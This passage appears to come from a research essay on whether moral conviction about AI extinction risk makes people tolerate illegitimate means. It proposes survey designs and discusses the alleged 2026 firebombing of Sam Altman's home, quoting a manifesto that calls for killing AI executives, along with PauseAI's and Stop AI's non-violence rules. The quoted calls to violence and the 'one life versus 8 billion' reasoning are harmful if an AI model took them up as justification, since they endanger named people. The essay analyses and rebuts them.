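Surveys should also control for economic grievances. In The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), researchers who monitor anti-AI posts online report that the posts mostly concern wealth, jobs, the environment and indifferent companies. Somebody who hates billionaires might excuse an attack on a data center without moral conviction about AI or fear of extinction. But the main analysis should not control for anger at AI companies, because moral conviction may cause that anger, and comparing only equally angry people could hide part of the effect of moral conviction.

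The outcomes should range from acts almost everyone accepts to acts almost everyone condemns. This would avoid the problem with "extreme action", as long as the researchers reported each act separately.

| What an opponent of AI does | Kind of means |
|---|---|
| Signs a petition to halt development | Lawful |
| Joins a march outside a company's offices | Lawful |
| Sits down in front of a data center's gates | Open, peaceful lawbreaking |
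| Knowingly exaggerates the danger on television | Lying |
| Steals confidential files and publishes them | Theft |
| Wrecks equipment in an empty data center | Sabotage |
| Beats up an AI executive | Violence |

For each act, participants would say whether it was justified and whether they would do it. The researchers could randomly tell some participants that the person was campaigning about something else, such as local taxes, to separate acceptance of the act from support for the cause. If people with strong convictions about AI excuse sabotage equally in both cases, they tolerate sabotage in general, but if they excuse it only when the target is AI, they do so because of the cause.

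PRRI's *Political Violence in America* found that 12 percent of Americans would justify imprisoning a political opponent without trial if that person posed a clear danger to the country. Someone who is sure that an AI company is about to kill everyone would see its chief executive as such a danger. That person might support locking him up but be horrified at the thought of hurting him, so it matters to distinguish between degrees of illegitimate action.

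### How many people it would take

Any effect is likely to be small, so the study would need a large sample. For a correlation of *r*, the number of people that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold is roughly

*n = (2.80 / z)² + 3*, where *z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]*

At *r* = 0.10, *z* is also about 0.10 and *n* is about 780. With a correlation this small, about 53 percent of people with above-average moral conviction would be above average in accepting illegitimate means, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 would take more than 3,100 people.

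This calculation suits a score that varies across the whole sample, such as an average over all the acts in the table. Violence is harder to study because so few people accept it. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), 5 percent of 1,115 Americans said it was sometimes justified for politicians to call for violence against their enemies. If 5 percent also accepted violence against AI companies, a survey of 1,000 people would include only about 50 of them. Some of those 50 might not mean it, since IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports that far fewer people endorse violence when a survey asks follow-up questions.

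If 7 percent of the more convinced half of the sample accepted violence and 3 percent of the other half did, a survey of 1,000 people would include only 50 who accepted violence, but it would still have a little over an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the halves. If the figures were 6 and 4 percent, the researchers would need about 3,700 people for the same chance.

Differences are even harder to detect in the group that matters most, people who have a strong moral conviction against building advanced AI and also expect it to cause human extinction. Suppose one person in ten belongs to this group, so that a survey of 1,000 would include 100 of them. If 5 percent of everyone else accepted violence and the rate in this group were twice as high, 10 of the 100 would accept it instead of 5, and the survey would detect the difference only about half the time. It would be better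 to recruit people from this group specifically and compare about 435 of them with 435 others, which would detect a doubling 80 percent of the time.

People with these convictions are easiest to find in groups that campaign against AI, but recruiting only from those groups could make them look more peaceful than they are. People who join a public campaign have already chosen a legitimate way of acting, and many such groups would expel a member who advocated violence. Screening a large general sample would take longer but be more representative.

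A single survey also could not show whether the conviction or the tolerance of illegitimate means came first. The researchers could question the same people again a year or two later, as Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues did after 573 days, or randomly assign participants to moral or practical arguments against AI.

ORI's *The End of the World* describes the closest study now under way, a project funded by the National Science Foundation that runs from 2025 to 2028. It will use nationally representative surveys and experiments to examine how Americans respond to the risk of human extinction, including what they intend to do to protect themselves. Adding the two standard items on moral conviction and a few questions about what people would excuse in others would take each respondent perhaps two minutes.

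## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the groups that warn of extinction

Surveys measure only what people say they would excuse or do. Before dawn on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It started a small fire on a gate and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly tried to break in and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

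If the allegations are true, a man who wrote that AI would cause human extinction tried to kill someone to prevent it. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say he was psychotic at the time. Even if he had been well, his one case would be little evidence about other people who fear extinction.

### What the suspect allegedly wrote

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document that police found on Moreno-Gama. Its first part was titled "Your Last Warning" and gave his name as the author. It called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and for others to join him. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take this as a divine sign to redeem himself. According to court papers quoted in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov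 cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), the document discussed "our impending extinction". The writer also said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example" and show that he was sincere.

The suspect had been writing about AI online for some time. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and called the development of AI "a race to the grave". KRDO reports that, in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

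Parts of the document sound like moral conviction. Saving everyone alive is about as absolute as an end can be, and the writer evidently thinks Altman has done wrong, since he tells him to seek redemption. In the remark about leading by example, he justifies the attack as a duty and does not mention whether killing Altman would stop anyone from building AI. This resembles the sense of obligation that Scott Morgan found in campus disputes.

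However, prosecutors chose which passages to quote, and people write manifestos partly to control how others see them. Nobody is known to have asked Moreno-Gama the standard questions about moral conviction. Even a high score would not have shown why he acted, since many peaceful campaigners would presumably score as high.

### The charges and the defense

The San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) lists 11 state charges, eight for the attack on the house and three for the events at OpenAI. Federal prosecutors separately charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10.

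The U.S. attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) leaves out the condition and reports that prosecutors were already treating the attack as terrorism.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been in an acute mental health crisis and that the case was "a property crime at best". The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* quotes her as saying he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI.

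Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing in May at which the two sides argued about Moreno-Gama's state of mind. Ward said he had no criminal record, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that he had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public.

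*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covers a July 8 hearing, where Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment, but the defense was not seeking it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. There seems to be no public report of its outcome, or of a conviction in either the state or the federal case.

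If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, his fear of extinction may have mattered less than his writings suggest. Delusions often draw on the worries of their time, so in another decade he might have attacked someone else for another reason. But he could have held a sincere moral conviction while psychotic, and weeks of planning don't rule out psychosis. We can't tell from the published facts whether he would have attacked anyone if he had been well, or if he had never read about the dangers of AI.

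### A shooting over data centers

On April 6, four days before the attack on Altman's home, police found evidence of gunshots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councilor in Indianapolis. Someone had left a note there that read "No Data Centers". Gibson said the shooting had endangered his child, according to CBS News, and police called it an isolated, targeted incident. They had not identified a suspect when the first reports appeared.

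The note did not mention AI or extinction. The Washington Times (2026) reports that data centers have become a heated issue across the United States because their demand for power typically raises people's utility bills. Police have not found the shooter, so the motive is unknown. The shooter may have been angry about bills or about a data center near their home, and may never have thought about whether AI could kill everyone.

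Warnings of extinction probably don't explain this attack, even if they explain the one on Altman's home. Moral conviction could still have played a part in both, since a person can think it deeply wrong to make poor families pay for a technology company's electricity.

Other opponents of data centers in Indianapolis turned to elections. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councilors in April to expect a fight in the next election if they went against their constituents on data centers.

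### What PauseAI and Stop AI allow

After the attack on Altman's home, reporters turned their attention to two groups that campaign against advanced AI, PauseAI and Stop AI. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and Holly Elmore leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI forbids violence and rejects civil disobedience that breaks the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore says she "kicked them out", and in 2024 they founded Stop AI.

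Like PauseAI, Stop AI has an absolute rule against violence, in statements as well as actions. But only PauseAI has an absolute rule against breaking the law, and Stop AI's founders were willing to break it peacefully. One of them, Reichstadter, had already been arrested once when he went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Peaceful lawbreaking is a mild form of illegitimate means, and people who do it openly usually accept the punishment.

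PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Moreno-Gama had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says that he had no role in the group and attended no events, and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The group banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them.

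Stop AI says that Moreno-Gama joined its online forum months before the attack and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and is PauseAI's largest funder, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

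PauseAI also argues that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because frightened people who find no lawful way to act may act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman much the same. Zaal's suggestion that people with moral convictions turn to hostile action when peaceful routes are closed somewhat supports this argument.

Moreno-Gama's case is not very good support for the idea that joining a peaceful group can keep people from violence. He had found both groups. One had warned him, and the other had told him that talk of violence would get him banned. Still, he only posted messages, and campaigning alongside other people might have affected him differently. Nobody can count the people who would have attacked someone if they had not joined a peaceful group, either.

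A ban on talk of violence may also drive away the people who most need someone to argue with them. But letting them stay could expose others to their ideas, and moderators would have to judge who was serious. Groups could keep the ban and have a moderator talk privately with anyone who asks about violence.

### Stop AI's break over non-violence

According to Goldman, Stop AI's cofounder Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence during an internal dispute in late 2025, in which he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders. He then disappeared. That November, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

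No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, Kirchner's case is in one way more troubling than Moreno-Gama's, because Kirchner had spent years campaigning peacefully and had helped found a group committed to doing so, while Moreno-Gama was a stranger to the movement who posted on a forum every few weeks. Kirchner would also be an example of a person with strong convictions whose independence from his peers made him less restrained.

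Stop AI says that it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to non-violence. So at least one person apparently lost faith in non-violence, while the others kept to it.

### Letters, protests and resignations

Most of what people with strong convictions about AI did in 2026 was lawful. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. In March, members of Stop AI had joined a protest in San Francisco called "Stop the AI Race". In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The Center for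 AI Safety's newsletter reported that he had warned of human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

The 1,100 signatures do not show that every signer expects extinction or sees AI in moral terms. Coxon's resignation is better evidence, because he said what he feared and gave up a job over it. Employees of AI companies have far more opportunity than outsiders to steal files or sabotage systems. An employee who believes the company may kill everyone, and responds by resigning and speaking out, has passed up those illegitimate means. Some employees may leak or sabotage without being caught, so the public record may make insiders look a little more law-abiding than they are.

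### Whether a belief in extinction removes every limit

Critics of the movement argue that anyone who really expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to stop at writing letters. About 8 billion people are alive, so killing one person would on average save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8 billion. Nobody can rule out an effect that small, so a believer who only counts lives could apparently justify almost any murder. Counting future generations as well would make the required effect even smaller.

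The same arithmetic can also be an argument against the murder. If the murder discredited the people calling for regulation and raised the chance of extinction by one in 8 billion, it would cause one more death on average, besides the victim's. Nobody can predict a killing's effect on world history to within one part in 8 billion, or even be sure whether it would help or hurt. The belief that humanity could go extinct makes the stakes enormous but does not show which action would lower the risk. A would-be attacker must also believe that the attack would help, and must not hold a rule against killing that overrides such calculations.

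Most people who fear extinction still seem to accept limits on what they may do to prevent it. The 38 percent of Americans who were very concerned about human survival in the Quinnipiac poll would be about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone over it. But the critics' argument is about people who are certain, which is much stronger than being very concerned. The survey of end-of-world beliefs is closer to a test of that argument, but it did not single out people who fear AI.

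### One attack among many believers

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million would carry out an attack over AI, and that a moral conviction about the danger raises the odds tenfold. One convinced person in 100,000 would then attack somebody. Conviction would have a very large effect, yet anyone who treated a convinced person as a future attacker would almost always be wrong.

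One attack also cannot show whether conviction has any effect, because the answer depends on how many people are convinced. The table uses the same invented odds.

| Invented number of convinced people | Attacks expected if conviction has no effect | Attacks expected if it raises the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 |

If 100,000 people have a moral conviction that AI will cause extinction, a single attack by one of them fits well with the conviction making attacks ten times as likely. If the conviction had no effect, there would be only about a one in ten chance of seeing any attack. If a million people have the conviction, a single attack is what we would expect with no effect, and a tenfold effect should have produced about ten. Nobody knows how many people have this conviction, or how often people without it attack AI companies. It is also uncertain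 whether Moreno-Gama should be counted, given what his lawyers say about his health.

Rare violence can still be a serious problem. Among 10 million convinced people, an effect that made violence ten times as likely would mean about 100 attackers instead of 10, and a single attack can kill. The police and the people at risk have good reason to care about such an increase, even though it would be too small to notice among ordinary believers.

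### Whether apocalyptic language feeds violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, thinks the warnings are dangerous. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language about AI can radicalize young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book about AI is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and said that Elmore never advocates violence but raises "the stakes about doom". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, also blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

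Moreno-Gama's alleged writings fit this account because they repeat claims that campaigners make in public. His post about being close to midnight resembles the title of a 2024 documentary in which Elmore appears, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, but this is weak evidence that he had seen it, since midnight has been a common image for catastrophe since atomic scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947.

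Repeating a claim also does not show that the claim caused the attack. Warnings might turn some peaceful people violent, or they might only give a target to people who would have attacked someone anyway. Either effect would put AI executives in more danger, but only the first would make violence more common. A troubled person may also seek out frightening material because of how they already feel. In Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, people responded weakly to messages about existential risk. This suggests that the warnings do not make the average reader want to act, but we can infer little from it about the rare person who becomes violent.

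Altman's opponents are not alone in warning of extinction. In 2023 he signed a public statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. After the attack he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to tone down their rhetoric. The experiments on hiring algorithms suggest that he was right to separate fear from rhetoric, since only the moral arguments strengthened people's moral convictions. If warnings about AI work the same way, calling executives murderers is more likely to produce moral conviction than estimating the chance of a disaster.

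Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can make them resentful, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

Even if the warnings cause some violence, it doesn't follow that people should stop giving them. If advanced AI might kill everyone, the public needs to know. But people who give warnings can avoid claiming more certainty than they have, and can say plainly what they think others should do and must not do.

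### Reasons to refuse violence

People who believe in the danger can reply that violence would fail. One executive's death would not stop OpenAI, let alone its competitors in other countries. The attack on Altman's home seems to have hurt the campaigners more than the company. Elmore had to answer questions about it when she wanted to talk about her demonstration, and Sizemore said some members of Stop AI had become anxious. The Luddites broke many machines, but Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the factories kept spreading.

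However, violence has sometimes worked, as when a war ended slavery in the United States. Someone who refrains from an attack only because they expect it to fail may change their mind if they come to think it would work. Expecting failure also may not deter someone who feels obliged to act, as Moreno-Gama may have felt.

A more cautious reply is that nobody can be certain enough of the effects to justify killing. The harm to the victim is nearly certain, while the benefit to humanity depends on a long chain of guesses about companies, governments and future machines. Mistakes are also more likely among people who are angry or ill, or who hear only from those who agree with them. But uncertainty alone does not rule out violence, since people take drastic action under uncertainty in wars, and a believer who became confident enough could again decide that killing was justified.

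An absolute rule against violence does not depend on forecasts. PauseAI writes that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for", a reason that would hold even if violence worked. A critic can object that this is inconsistent with treating extinction as worse than anything else. If killing one person were the only way to save 8 billion, a believer would have to give up either the rule or the goal of preventing extinction.

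Some philosophers accept that a rule against killing gives way when enough lives are at stake, but a person can agree and still follow the rule in practice. Many people have been sure that only a murder could save their country or their faith, and nearly all of them were wrong. Someone who reaches the same conclusion about AI should therefore suspect a mistake in their reasoning before deciding that their case is the rare exception. If they have ruled out violence in advance, they do not have to trust their judgment when it is least reliable.

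This only works if the person believes in the constraint. PauseAI and Stop AI can write one into their rules and expel members who break it, but they cannot make anyone believe in it. Kirchner reportedly wanted Stop AI to abandon its constraint, and Moreno-Gama stopped posting on the forum where he could not talk about violence.
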